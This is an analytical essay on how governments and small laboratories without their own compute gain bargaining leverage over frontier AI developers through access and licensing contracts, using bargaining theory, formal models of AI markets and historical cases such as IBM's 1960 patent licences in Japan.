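# Leverage over frontier AI through access and licensing rather than owning compute

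## What is licensed and what leverage means

Leverage over frontier AI through access and licensing is influence that a state or firm gains by contract, without owning the machines that run the most capable systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train and run such models, measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips. A government that cannot afford as much compute as a frontier developer may still buy guaranteed use of a foreign model. A small laboratory in the same position may license its training methods to a company with far more hardware. Both hope to influence the price, the continuity of supply or the way the technology develops.

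They have to deal with one of the owners because so few companies own the hardware. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The estimate misses some chips and converts the rest into a common unit by their rated speed, so the exact share is uncertain.

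The cost of frontier compute keeps others from owning it. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). With Oracle included, the group's capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was $556.9 billion, more than the cash its businesses generated, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the Anthropic-Amazon complex at New Carlisle, Indiana, which had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin for 2028 with more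 than twice New Carlisle's present capacity. Epoch's power figures are estimates, and about one in five is likely to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

Owning compute and building frontier models are separate businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most governments cannot afford to rent at this scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). India's national compute programme has a total budget of $1.25 billion (Ereli, *The Compute Hierarchy*, 2026), which would cover less than two weeks of Anthropic's spending at that rate. Researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, conclude that no middle power (roughly, a state with real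 economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier developer of its own) can match American or Chinese spending, though they think some control and leverage remain possible.

### Forms of access and licence

AI contracts differ mainly in how much the supplier hands over. In a license, the licensor grants the licensee the use of a technology.

| Form | What changes hands | Can the licensor withdraw it? | Can the licensee build on it? |
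|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The model's answers; the model stays on the supplier's or a cloud firm's servers | Yes, at once | Applications, and some tuning with the supplier's tools; terms of use commonly forbid training a rival model on the answers |
| Weights run in the customer's own data centre | A copy of the trained model | With difficulty, unless the copy carries a technical lock; the supplier can always withhold updates | Tuning and integration, as far as the contract and any lock allow |
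| Licence to models and products | The right to run, embed or resell certain models, sometimes including future ones | On expiry or breach, as the contract provides | Products, yes; a competing model only if the contract permits it |
| Licence to research methods with know-how | Training methods, code, unpublished results, often the time of expert staff | The legal right to use them, yes; what the licensee's staff have learnt, no | Yes, including new models, given enough compute and data |
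| Open-weight release | The weights, to anyone who downloads them | Not for copies already in circulation | Yes, within the licence terms, but usually without the training data or the full method |

Hosted access is the form most customers know. They send requests to a model on someone else's servers and get answers back. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observed that whoever controls a hub through which others must pass can watch the traffic and cut off particular users, an idea that Ereli applies to compute. Whoever hosts an AI model can do both, and the host's government can order it to cut users off. After the June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models, the main reaction abroad was alarm at an American "kill switch", according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop that Stanford held that month with the Carnegie Endowment for International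 Peace.

A customer that holds the weights has much less to fear from such an order. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it without the developer. A supplier can limit this independence by delivering the weights encrypted, inside hardware that the customer cannot open. It also keeps some leverage that acts more slowly, because a fixed copy becomes outdated. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40% against Opus 5. Part of that came from a lower price and part from greater efficiency. A customer with its own copy of the older model would get neither without a new contract.

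A licence to models and products usually serves a company that wants to sell AI to its own customers. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is the best-known case. The licence's term matters as much as its price, because rights to only today's models lose value with each new release, while rights to every model before a given date tie the developer to the licensee for years.

The value of a licence to research methods lies mostly in know-how, the unpublished knowledge of how to train and run models well that is held by staff and recorded in internal code and notes. Anyone can use a published method unless it is patented. To give some idea of what the unpublished part is worth, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments,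 basic research and generating synthetic training data. A competitor who learns what worked can skip much of the exploration and replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost. The size of that fraction is hard to estimate, because Epoch AI's figures cover one company in one year and the competitor would still have to make or buy some of the data.

In an open-weight release, a developer lets anyone download the model's weights without negotiation and keeps little direct control over users. This affects leverage because it changes what everyone else can do when a negotiation fails.

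### Licensing in and licensing out

Parties without compute can use these forms in two ways. A state or firm can license technology from a compute-rich supplier, paying for hosted access, weights or the right to resell. Or a small laboratory, or a state whose researchers have good algorithms, can license methods to a company that has the compute to use them. A party's sources of leverage depend on whether it is the customer or the licensor.

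A customer's leverage depends on what it can offer or refuse. Participants in the Stanford workshop named scarce inputs such as critical minerals or cheap energy, a market that suppliers cannot do without, and valuable local data. They also warned that a state might be able to use this kind of leverage only once, because suppliers would then find substitutes. States with no such asset have no obvious source of leverage.

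The leverage of a party that licenses its methods to a compute owner depends on being ahead. The party must know something that the owner does not know and could not soon find out, and its position is strongest if it can credibly threaten to take that knowledge to a rival. It cannot threaten to take back a method it has already handed over, so its leverage then depends on the next method.

Two companies can have leverage over each other. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic depends on these companies for chips, while their cloud customers want its models. Anthropic may therefore have little leverage over Amazon as a buyer of chips but a lot as a seller of models in the same year.

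### Leverage and outside options

Leverage, or bargaining power, is the ability to get better terms because the other side loses more if there is no deal. A party's outside option is what it would have without a deal. Suppose a café buys its bread from the only bakery in a village. Without a deal, the café has no breakfast to sell and the bakery loses one of its forty customers, so the bakery can largely set the price. Buying an oven would lower the price the café pays even if the owner never used it, because she would need the bakery less. If the bakery instead agrees to teach the café's staff to bake, it can charge well for the lessons, but it will have little left to sell at the next renewal unless it has developed better bread by then.

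An open-weight model can serve as a fallback for a country that relies on foreign AI. The Stanford memo describes countries that seek assured access to foreign models while also building domestic capacity or adapting foreign open models in case that access is cut off. The fallback improves their terms only to the extent that it could replace the foreign model. A cheap local model may be good enough for translating government forms but useless for defending a power grid against attackers who have a frontier model. According to the memo, many national strategies do not yet distinguish between these two kinds of need.

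Long spending commitments weaken a company's outside option. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's obligations to its suppliers with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI on terms running into 2029 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). If a large customer threatens to leave, Anthropic still owes most of that money, so it has reason to lower its price.

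Anthropic has some protection against its suppliers because it runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. However, the suppliers have other buyers waiting. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). While that shortage lasts, a compute owner who loses one customer can soon find another. If the building boom ends in a glut, the owner will need customers more than they need any particular supplier.

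### Whether leverage lasts

For a party without compute, good terms in one contract are worth much less than good terms that survive renewal. Their survival depends largely on whether the licensor keeps its bargaining power as the licensee's compute and data grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, so a licensor who signs with such a company may face a counterpart with far more compute two years later.

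The growth could favour either side. A method that cuts training compute by a fifth saves $2 million on a $10 million run and $200 million on a $1 billion run, so a richer licensee should be willing to pay more for it. But the richer licensee can also afford more experiments, and may find the method, or one nearly as good, on its own. Similarly, more data can make a licensed method more productive or make the licensee less dependent on clever methods.

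The other uncertainty is how fast methods spread without a licence. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute. Diffusion is the spread of a method or capability from its first holders to others. It happens through published papers, staff who change employers, open-weight models and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If rivals can match a secret method in six months, a licence to it is worth about six months' head start. Fast diffusion is therefore bad for a small laboratory that wants to license its methods to others. It is good for a state seeking a licence, because other people pay to improve the methods the state can use without one. The Stanford workshop treated as unresolved whether a few developers will pull away from everyone else or open models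 will stay competitive for most purposes.

Direct evidence on either uncertainty is scarce, partly because AI companies keep most of their contract terms confidential and partly because the contracts are so young. Most of what exists bears on them at one remove:

- Economic models work out the conditions under which a licensor's power would last, but cannot establish whether AI meets them.
- Licensing in older industries has a long record, though seldom with licensees whose main input quadruples in a year.
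- Statistical studies of AI models estimate how much of a model's performance compute explains, which bounds what is left for better methods without putting a price on them.
- Catch-up times measure how soon followers match a leader, whether they copied, distilled or worked it out alone.

The most direct evidence about bargaining comes from contracts between AI firms and from governments' dealings with suppliers, but there are few such cases, and the parties usually wanted several things at once. Policy analysts draw on all this evidence when they advise states, so their proposals can be no better supported than the evidence is.

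## Economic models of licensing and bargaining

In economic theory, a licensor and a licensee bargain over the gain from a deal. Each has an outside option, which is what it would get without the deal, and they sign only if together they would do better with the deal than without it. A short formula describes how they split the gain, and it can be used to give a first answer to whether the licensor keeps its power as the licensee grows.

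### The bargaining formula

Let V be the value that a deal creates for the two sides together. Call the licensee's outside option l, the licensor's outside option s, and the licensor's share of the gain b, a number between 0 and 1. The licensor receives

F = s + b(V − l − s)

and the licensee keeps V − F. The expression in brackets is the gain from agreement. If it is negative, the two sides have no reason to sign.

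The formula comes from John Nash's bargaining solution, in which the parties settle on the payment that maximizes the product of their gains. When their bargaining strengths differ, the product becomes (F − s)^b × (V − F − l)^(1 − b), which is largest when b(V − F − l) = (1 − b)(F − s). Solving for F gives the formula. For the equal case, b = 0.5, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that Nash's rule is the only one that meets four requirements. The rule must waste no value and must give equal shares to parties in identical positions. Its result must not change if either side measures its payoff in different units or from a different starting point, or if an option that nobody would have chosen is removed.

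Suppose a small laboratory licenses a training method to a company with a lot of compute, and the deal is worth $100 million a year to the two combined (all figures are invented). Without the deal, the company would make $40 million a year with its existing methods, and the laboratory would make $10 million from other work. The gain from the deal is $50 million, and if they split it equally, the laboratory receives 10 + 0.5 × 50 = $35 million. Two years later, the company has far more compute and the two sides bargain again.

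| Situation | V | l | s | Licensor receives (F) | Licensee keeps | Licensee's loss without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contract | 100 | 40 | 10 | 35 | 65 | 25 |
| Compute mainly makes the method more valuable | 160 | 90 | 10 | 40 | 120 | 30 |
| Compute mainly helps the company do without it | 160 | 120 | 10 | 25 | 135 | 15 |

The value of the deal rises by 60 in both of the later cases. If the company's outside option rises by only 50, the laboratory earns 5 more than before. If it rises by 80, perhaps because the company can now run enough experiments to find most of the method itself, the laboratory earns 10 less. If s and b stay the same, F changes by b times the difference between the change in V and the change in l. The licensor gains from the licensee's growth only while V rises faster than l. Whether better methods become more valuable with scale is an empirical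 question.

Even in the favourable case, the laboratory's position weakens in one respect. Its payment rises from 35 to 40, but without the licence the company would now lose 30 out of 120, compared with 25 out of 65 before. The threat to end the contract therefore matters less to the company as a whole. This may not concern a laboratory that wants income, but it probably should concern a state that wants a say in how the company behaves.

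The other two terms, b and s, can also change. A licensee with plenty of cash can outwait a laboratory that has to meet payroll, so b may fall as the financial gap between them widens. At V = 160 and l = 90, a fall in b from 0.5 to 0.3 would cut the payment from 40 to 28, which is less than the laboratory earned at the start. But a rival bidder raises s. If another compute owner offered the laboratory 30, the fee in the worst case in the table would rise from 25 to 35. Exclusive licences are expensive partly because the licensor gives up the rival offers that would have supported its price later.

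### Selling knowledge

A licensor of methods sells information. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes the central difficulty in selling it. Buyers cannot know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it without paying. They may therefore bid according to what similar information has been worth in the past, so a laboratory with a run of good results can charge more than an unknown laboratory with an equally good method. An AI laboratory can reduce the problem by letting the buyer test a finished model without revealing how it trained the model. But a compute-rich buyer most needs to know how the method would perform in a training run a hundred times larger, and cannot learn this from the test.

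Arrow also pointed out that a buyer can reproduce information at little or no cost, so any one purchaser can destroy the seller's monopoly. Legal rights give only partial protection, because an item of information is hard to define and distinguish from similar ones, and staff take what they know from firm to firm. The owner could keep the information secret and use it alone, but others may be able to exploit it better. This is the position of a laboratory without compute, so its s is low.

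He observes that knowledge of how to produce something is useful whatever the quantity produced. This favours the licensor because it means V can rise with the licensee's compute.

If the company learns to reproduce the method, the laboratory can charge less when the contract is renewed. For example, if the company's staff learn enough during the first contract to keep 80% of what the method adds, the company's outside option rises from 40 to 88, while V stays at 100. The laboratory's next fee is then 10 + 0.5 × (100 − 88 − 10) = 11, only 1 more than it could earn elsewhere.

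Political economists call this kind of decline an obsolescing bargain. The term comes from foreign investment in mines and oil fields. A mining company has leverage over a host government while it is deciding whether to invest. Once it has spent its money on a mine that it cannot move, the government can demand better terms. A laboratory that licenses know-how is in a similar position because it cannot take back what it has taught. A government that hosts a foreign company's data centres may gain leverage over that company in the same way. But this leverage is unlikely to last as long as it would with a mine, because AI chips become outdated within years and the owner can decline to replace them.

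A licensor that expects its leverage to fade can keep its total income by charging more up front. In a two-year version of the example, both sides know that signing now will cut next year's fee from 35 to 11. The company gains 24 from this and the laboratory loses 24, so the bargaining solution raises the first fee by 24, to 59. Over two years the laboratory receives 70, the same as if the company had learnt nothing.

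This remedy needs a buyer willing to pay 59 at the start for something it cannot yet judge, and Arrow's argument suggests that many buyers would refuse. It is also of little use to a state that wants lasting influence, because an early payment does not give the state a say in decisions that the licensee will make years later.

### Complementary assets and ownership

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 article, the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often lose out to the firms that follow them. He attributed this largely to how easily others can copy the invention and who owns its complementary assets, the other things needed to make money from it, such as factories, sales networks and repair services. When protection is tight, as with the secret formula for Coca-Cola syrup, an inventor that owns none of these assets can often simply license the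 technology. When protection is loose, imitators appear quickly, and profit depends on the terms on which each firm can get the complementary assets. Teece regarded tight protection as the exception. His example of a technology that is almost impossible to protect is an algorithm, the Simplex method for solving optimisation problems.

Three decades later, Teece (2018) took a similar view of digital technology in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*. He classed AI as an enabling technology, one that keeps improving and makes further inventions possible in other products. He argued that the pioneers of such technologies typically collect only a tiny fraction of the value they create, because so much of it spills over to others. Much deep-learning software was already free to use, so the user's advantage came from complements such as large amounts of good data.

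In the formula, loose protection raises l, and dependence on somebody else's assets lowers s. How much this hurts a laboratory depends on whether compute is a generic asset, which anyone can obtain on ordinary terms, or a scarce one. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless*, call it generic because anyone can rent it. That is reasonable for a firm that adapts an existing model, but it describes frontier training poorly while the current compute shortage lasts. Teece's theory therefore predicts that if a laboratory has a good method but no hardware, the compute owner will take most of the profit, unless the laboratory can get several owners to bid against each other.

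*Going Headless* makes a conceptual argument, without a formal model, about companies that sell specialised AI products for fields such as accounting, law and health care. These companies face pressure to become mere tools that a general-purpose AI agent calls on. Hydari and Muzaffar think that the agent's operator can weaken them without breaking any contract, by building its own version of the tool, routing users to another supplier, or learning from the requests that pass through its system. They advise specialist firms to hold on to assets that the AI depends on and that depend on the AI, such as professional sign-off, regulated procedures, evidence trails and trusted records.

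The advice may suit governments better than laboratories. A government often decides who may sign off a medical or legal judgment and keeps some of the records involved, and a supplier cannot replace that authority or those records by buying more chips. Still, Hydari and Muzaffar expect some of this protection to erode as AI outputs become standardised and regulators accept new ways of checking them.

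Their appendix applies two older theories to firms that do have a negotiated contract. The economist Oliver Williamson's hold-up problem arises when one party makes an investment that is worth much more inside a relationship than outside it. Once it has spent the money, the other party can demand better terms. Suppose a laboratory could spend 20 on adapting its method to one company's chips, which would add 30 to the value of their deal but only 5 to what the laboratory could earn elsewhere. The laboratory's fee would rise by 5 plus half of the remaining 25, or 17.5. That is less than the 20 it would spend, so it would not do the work, although the two sides together would gain 10. If the same work were worth 15 elsewhere, the fee would rise by 22.5 and the laboratory would go ahead. A method that runs on many kinds of hardware thus protects its owner's bargaining position and incentive to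 keep improving the method.

The theory of Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore starts from the fact that no contract can cover every event. When something happens that the contract does not cover, whoever controls the relevant asset decides what to do. People expect this, so they invest most in assets they control. The compute owner usually decides which experiments get priority, when to upgrade hardware and which products to launch. A licensor whose income depends on these choices has less reason to invest in the relationship, even if the contract gives it a good share of the revenue. The theory also suggests why a state might want to own a modest amount of compute even if renting were cheaper, because it would keep control over uses that no contract had foreseen.

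### Competing research and competing licensors

The licensee's outside option includes the research it could do for itself. Suppose the company in the first contract could spend 20 on a programme with an even chance of matching the laboratory's method. A match would be worth another 60, so the programme is worth 10 on average after its cost. This raises the company's outside option from 40 to 50 and lowers the laboratory's fee from 35 to 30. If more compute raised the chance of success to 80%, the outside option would be 68 and the fee 21, even if the company never started the programme.

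A licensor has a reason to offer good terms early, before the other side has hired a research team. Economists of licensing see such offers as a way to discourage a rival's own research. A discount today can cost the licensor less than a permanently weaker bargaining position. The argument holds only if a licence replaces the licensee's research. A licence to AI training methods may well encourage that research instead, because engineers who understand a method are better placed to improve on it. Hosted access seems more likely to discourage research, because a government that can buy good answers cheaply has less reason to pay for a national laboratory. That leaves the supplier in a stronger bargaining position when the contract ends.

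Competition from other licensors can reduce a laboratory's fee. If a second laboratory offers a method worth 90 to the company and will accept 15 for it, the company's outside option is 75, and the first laboratory's fee falls from 35 to 17.5. All owners of such methods gain from keeping them scarce, but the second laboratory may still sell cheaply because it collects its whole fee and bears only part of the damage. Suppose two laboratories also sell AI products, and each licence brings in 15 but creates a stronger competitor that costs each laboratory 10. Either one gains 5 by licensing alone. If both license, each collects 15 but loses 20, leaving both worse off than if neither had licensed.

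Laboratories without products lose least from a stronger competitor and should be the most willing to license. Small laboratories that lack compute often have no products, so methods known to several of them are likely to be cheap to license. An open-weight release pushes fees down further, because it gives every licensee a fallback with no licence fee.

### Contract terms that preserve power

Licensors use contract terms that slow the improvement of the licensee's outside option or improve the licensor's. The most effective is probably a continuing supply of something the licensee cannot make. Teece gives the example of petrochemical processes that depend on a proprietary catalyst. The licensor can forbid customers to analyse the catalyst, but it is protected mainly because analysis would not show them how to make it. A licensee that breaks the contract may lose its supply and have to close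 the plant.

In AI, regular updates can serve as the catalyst. The company that had learnt 80% of the method would pay only 11 at renewal. If the laboratory has found improvements worth another 40 that the company can get only by renewing, V is 140, l is still 88, and the fee recovers to 31. The value of the term depends on the laboratory's research. If the company could find the same improvements itself, l would rise too, and the fee would not recover.

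A field-of-use limit lets the licensee use a technology only for stated purposes, such as medical products or one language. The licensor can then sell the other uses to someone else, which keeps s high. A state could in principle use such a limit to keep a method out of weapons. These limits are easiest to enforce with hosted access and much harder to enforce with training methods, because a finished model may carry little trace of the methods behind it, and the licensee can apply a lesson from one project to another without copying any code.

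A grant-back obliges the licensee to license its improvements to the licensor. It can help a small laboratory that licenses to a company with growing compute, because the company will run more experiments and the laboratory will share in what they reveal. At the next renewal, the laboratory would still know something that other companies want. But the company has less reason to look for improvements if it must license them back, particularly if the laboratory may pass them on to the company's competitors, and it will pay less for a licence on those terms. Some improvements will work only on very large clusters, so the laboratory can gain from them only by licensing them to another compute owner, which the company will want to forbid.

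Suppliers of hosted models usually ban customers from training rival models on the answers, which keeps customers from using their purchases to build an outside option. The ban works only if the supplier can detect breaches, which is harder when a customer spreads its requests over many accounts. Customers need protection too, because the supplier may learn from their requests how to replace them. Hydari and Muzaffar report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer business terms that exclude customers' data from training by default. They add that outsiders can hardly verify whether a supplier is only monitoring its service or also learning from it.

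They recommend further terms for firms that depend on a larger partner: a minimum contract length, notice before the partner withdraws an interface, audit rights, and help with moving elsewhere when the contract ends. These terms could be equally useful to a government buying access. A supplier could still leave, but the customer would have time to find a substitute, so a threat to withdraw would be weaker.

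### Formal models of AI contracts

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer that sells access to its model over two periods to a deployer, a firm that builds an application on it. At the start, the developer chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much documentation, tooling and access to the model's inner workings to release. In the second period, a rival developer offers another model at a low fee.

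Openness makes the developer's own model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more. It also helps the rival, because the deployer can reuse the public tools when it switches. But using the model makes it cheaper to stay, because the deployer's staff learn its particular strengths and failures. In the second period both developers charge the same low fee, and the deployer stays with the first developer if kQ ≥ η, where Q is the amount of first-period use, k is the strength of this model-specific learning and η is the first developer's initial openness.

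The developer's best strategy depends on k. When learning is weak, it charges the high fee, opens its model fully and lets the deployer go, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest. When learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the deployer stays (Defend). When learning is stronger still, it cuts the fee to build up use and can then be more open (Dominate). With the values behind one of the paper's charts, the deployer stays if openness is at most about 0.32 at the high fee or 0.38 at the low fee, where full openness is 0.55. Profit over the two periods is about 25 for Harvest, 36 for Defend and 26 for Dominate, so a developer in that market would restrict openness.

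In this model the customer's growing use strengthens the supplier, whereas in the bargaining example the licensee's growth threatened the licensor. The outcomes differ because experience with the quirks of one AI model is worth little elsewhere, while knowledge of how to train models is useful with any supplier or none. An extension of the model supports this reading, since the developer finds it harder to keep a deployer that can take some of its experience to another supplier. Buyers of hosted access can therefore protect themselves by building tests, data pipelines and staff skills that work with several AI models.

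Xu and colleagues also find that governments can make matters worse. A rule requiring full openness can lead a developer to stop trying to keep the deployer and raise its fee immediately, which can reduce use in the first period. A small subsidy for using AI models sometimes benefits everyone in the market, but it can also lead a developer that would have charged the low fee to charge the high one and restrict openness. The fee may then rise by more than the subsidy, so the deployer pays more. A state that subsidises the use of foreign models should therefore expect the subsidy to affect the supplier's prices.

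These results depend on a market in which competing models are about equally capable, a rival is sure to arrive, and the deployer considers only its current profit when deciding how much to invest. The deployer also never trains its own model, so the paper has little bearing on a licensee that owns a great deal of compute. Market data don't show how large k is because, as Xu and colleagues point out, differences in capability or marketing could produce the same pattern of prices and customer loyalty. They suggest measuring k by comparing how teams with different amounts of experience handle a new adaptation task.

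In the economic model by Qiu and colleagues, a generalist that owns a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it to one field bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then decides how open to make its model on a scale from 0 to 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. With equal revenue shares and low running costs, the specialist adds about 0.19 to the model's performance if openness is 0.5 but only about 0.0025 if it is 0.01.

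Yet the generalist often prefers a closed model. In one example with a strong base model and no regulation, openness is 0.01 and the specialist adds almost nothing. The two sides end up with 0.492 and 0.491. The split is nearly even largely because neither side has an outside option in this set-up, so the formula with b = 0.5 divides the whole net value in half. In practice, a generalist could usually find another specialist and a specialist could often find another model, so we can't tell from this result which of them would have leverage.

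Because the generalist chooses openness after bargaining with the specialist, it can weaken what they agreed. If it releases a fully open model, for example, there are no licence fees left to divide. This suggests that a share of revenue or a low price may be worth little to a state negotiating access unless it also has control over later decisions about versions and features. In the economic model, regulation can benefit both sides when the base model is weak, by pushing the generalist towards a degree of openness it would not have chosen. When the base model is strong, openness rules at best move value from the generalist to the specialist. Very strict rules leave both worse off or drive the generalist out of the market.

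Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, add competition between customers. In their model, one provider sells two rival firms both fine-tuning, which adapts the model using the firm's own data, and inference, which runs the model to answer users' requests. Their example is Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both built legal assistants on OpenAI's models. The quality of each firm's product equals the quality of the base model plus the amount of data the firm supplies for tuning. The provider sets its prices first, then the firms choose how much data to prepare, and finally they set the prices of their products.

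As computing costs fall, the provider's profit rises and consumers benefit, but the firms' profits may fall. Stronger competition on quality always helps the provider at the firms' expense, because each firm buys more tuning to keep up with the other. Stronger price competition can help the firms, because they earn less from each improvement in quality and buy less tuning, and the provider cuts its tuning price to regain sales. A country whose companies all build on one foreign model could thus see better products at home while more of the profit goes abroad. However, the firms in this analysis have no other provider, and a capable open-weight model would limit what the provider could charge.

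Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, consider a whole country that imports AI from a foreign seller with market power. The seller charges each domestic firm a fixed access fee, φ, and a usage fee, p, for each unit of output. Firms that adopt AI stop employing unskilled workers, who move to another sector, where their wages fall. The seller can raise its fees until a firm would do just as well by returning to the old technology while its competitors kept using AI. The limit, which Athey and Scott Morton call the adoption frontier, is

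p ≤ m × (K/(K + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − c

where m is the cost of a unit made with the old technology, K the firm's fixed costs apart from the access fee, c the cost of the skilled labour that an AI-using firm still needs for each unit, and σ a measure of how readily buyers switch between firms' products. Take m = 10, K = 100, c = 4 and σ = 3. With no access fee, the seller can charge up to 6 per unit. With an access fee of 44 it can charge about 4.33, if wages stay the same. A government that capped the usage fee at 4.33 would leave room for that access fee, and for this reason Athey and Scott Morton recommend regulating both fees together.

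At the frontier the seller has taken all the gain it can, so b = 1 in the bargaining formula. With V = 100 and l = 40, the fee would be 60, leaving the buyer no better off than without the deal. But national income can fall even though every firm chose freely to adopt, because no firm takes into account that its own adoption lowers wages or that its fees leave the country. Displaced workers may lose when AI arrives and again when its price rises.

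Athey and Scott Morton think that local data, finance, compute or talent could give a country a better outside option, and that open models may restrain prices. They add that adopting AI can worsen the outside option, because a country that lets AI replace domestic production may lose skills and supply chains that are costly to rebuild. In the earlier example, with equal bargaining strength, if the outside option falls from 40 to 20, the fee rises from 35 to 45 at the next renewal. They call their models deliberately stylised and offer them as a research agenda. In the main model the seller sets its fees without bargaining, so the model cannot be used to estimate how much a government might gain by negotiating for all its firms at once.

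### Assumptions that AI strains

The bargaining formula depends on V and l, and in AI either can change before the contract ends. Suppose a company agrees to pay 40 a year when V is 160 and l is 90. If a new open-weight model raises l to 120 a month later, the company would pay only 25 under a fresh contract, so it will press for better terms or look for a way out. A longer contract shifts more of this risk from the licensor to the buyer, which makes the contract's length another thing to bargain over. The formula also treats F as money. Safety commitments, a seat on a committee or priority in a shortage are harder to divide, and the two sides may disagree about what they are worth.

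Outside options are usually private. A laboratory cannot see how far its licensee's own research has progressed. Suppose V is 100, the laboratory's outside option is 10, and the company's is equally likely to be 40 or 80. The laboratory makes one final offer. At a price of 20 the company always accepts. At 60 it accepts only if its outside option is 40, so the laboratory's expected payoff is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35. The laboratory therefore asks for 60, and half the time there is no deal, even though a licence would have created a joint gain of 10. In models with known outside options, the parties always agree when there is something to gain, so these models understate the risk of breakdown.

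Bargaining theorists also disagree about when an outside option matters. The formula gives it weight even if the party would never use it. In an alternative view, the two sides split V equally unless one of them could do better by leaving, in which case that party gets just enough to stay. In the worked example, the laboratory would then receive 50 at first, 70 when l rises to 90 and 40 when l rises to 120. As before, the fee rises in one case and falls in the other. But a weak domestic alternative would not improve a government's terms, because the government's threat to use it would not be believable.

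Perhaps the weakest assumption in these models is that the licensor can enforce its rights. Teece likens a patent to a passport, because it lets the holder begin the often expensive process of enforcing it and possibly collecting royalties. Secret methods are even harder to defend, because the licensor must first find out that somebody has used them. A foreign supplier's government can also override its contracts, as the US order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed.

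That risk can hurt the supplier too. Suppose a state values uninterrupted access at 100 and its own alternative at 40, and the supplier's outside option is 10. If there is a 20% chance that the supplier stops access, and a sudden stop would leave the state with 10, the deal's expected value to the state is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82. The fee falls from 35 to 26. The supplier would earn 9 more if it could credibly promise never to cut off its customer, but it cannot make that promise alone if its own government can overrule it.

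## What technology licensing in other industries shows

Technology licensing in older industries goes back far enough to show what happened to the licensors afterwards. Japan in 1960, Taiwan in 1976 and China from the 1980s each wanted a technology that foreign companies held, much as a government without frontier AI does now. Other cases are closer to that of a laboratory without compute, because a small inventor dealt with a richer partner. Micron, then a young American chip company, licensed a memory-chip design to Samsung in 1983, and small biotechnology companies regularly license their research to large drug makers.

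### A state that bargains for its firms

In the 1950s IBM refused to license its basic computer patents to Japanese manufacturers. But Japan's exchange controls prevented its subsidiary, IBM Japan, from sending patent and technical fees home. In 1956 the subsidiary planned an agreement with IBM that would solve this problem, but the Japanese government would not approve it without conditions. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) mediated between IBM and the manufacturers. In October 1960 MITI accepted IBM's counterproposal in full, and in return IBM agreed to license the patents, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Japanese computer manufacturers reach basic patent agreement with IBM* (2020).

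By November, eight companies, including NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba, had initialled agreements. The agreements let them use IBM's current and future patents for five years in return for royalties of 5% on systems and machines and 1% on components. More companies signed later.

In the bargaining formula, the exchange controls lowered IBM's outside option, because without a deal it could earn fees in Japan but could not take them home. A manufacturer that approached IBM alone would probably have had little to offer. MITI got access for all the manufacturers, though not obviously at a low price, and the talks took four years from IBM Japan's first plan. The strength of the licensor's patents also mattered. Sperry Rand, an American rival of IBM, negotiated with MITI and Toshiba in the same period but had filed fewer patents in Japan. It gained less from its talks and fell behind in the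 Japanese market.

IBM did not quickly lose its lead after granting the licences. Japanese companies chose to build machines compatible with IBM's because customers wanted to keep the software they had built up for IBM's machines, and software came to make up more than 70% of the cost of a computer system, according to a Japanese industry account in the US House of Representatives' *The Japanese Conspiracy* (1989). The text, which is hostile to Japan, also acknowledges that early versions sold poorly even there. As long as the companies followed that strategy, they had to match each new IBM design. In 1982 an FBI sting caught Hitachi engineers trying to buy IBM's secrets, more than twenty years after Hitachi had licensed IBM's patents, so the patents evidently did not supply all the know-how that Hitachi wanted.

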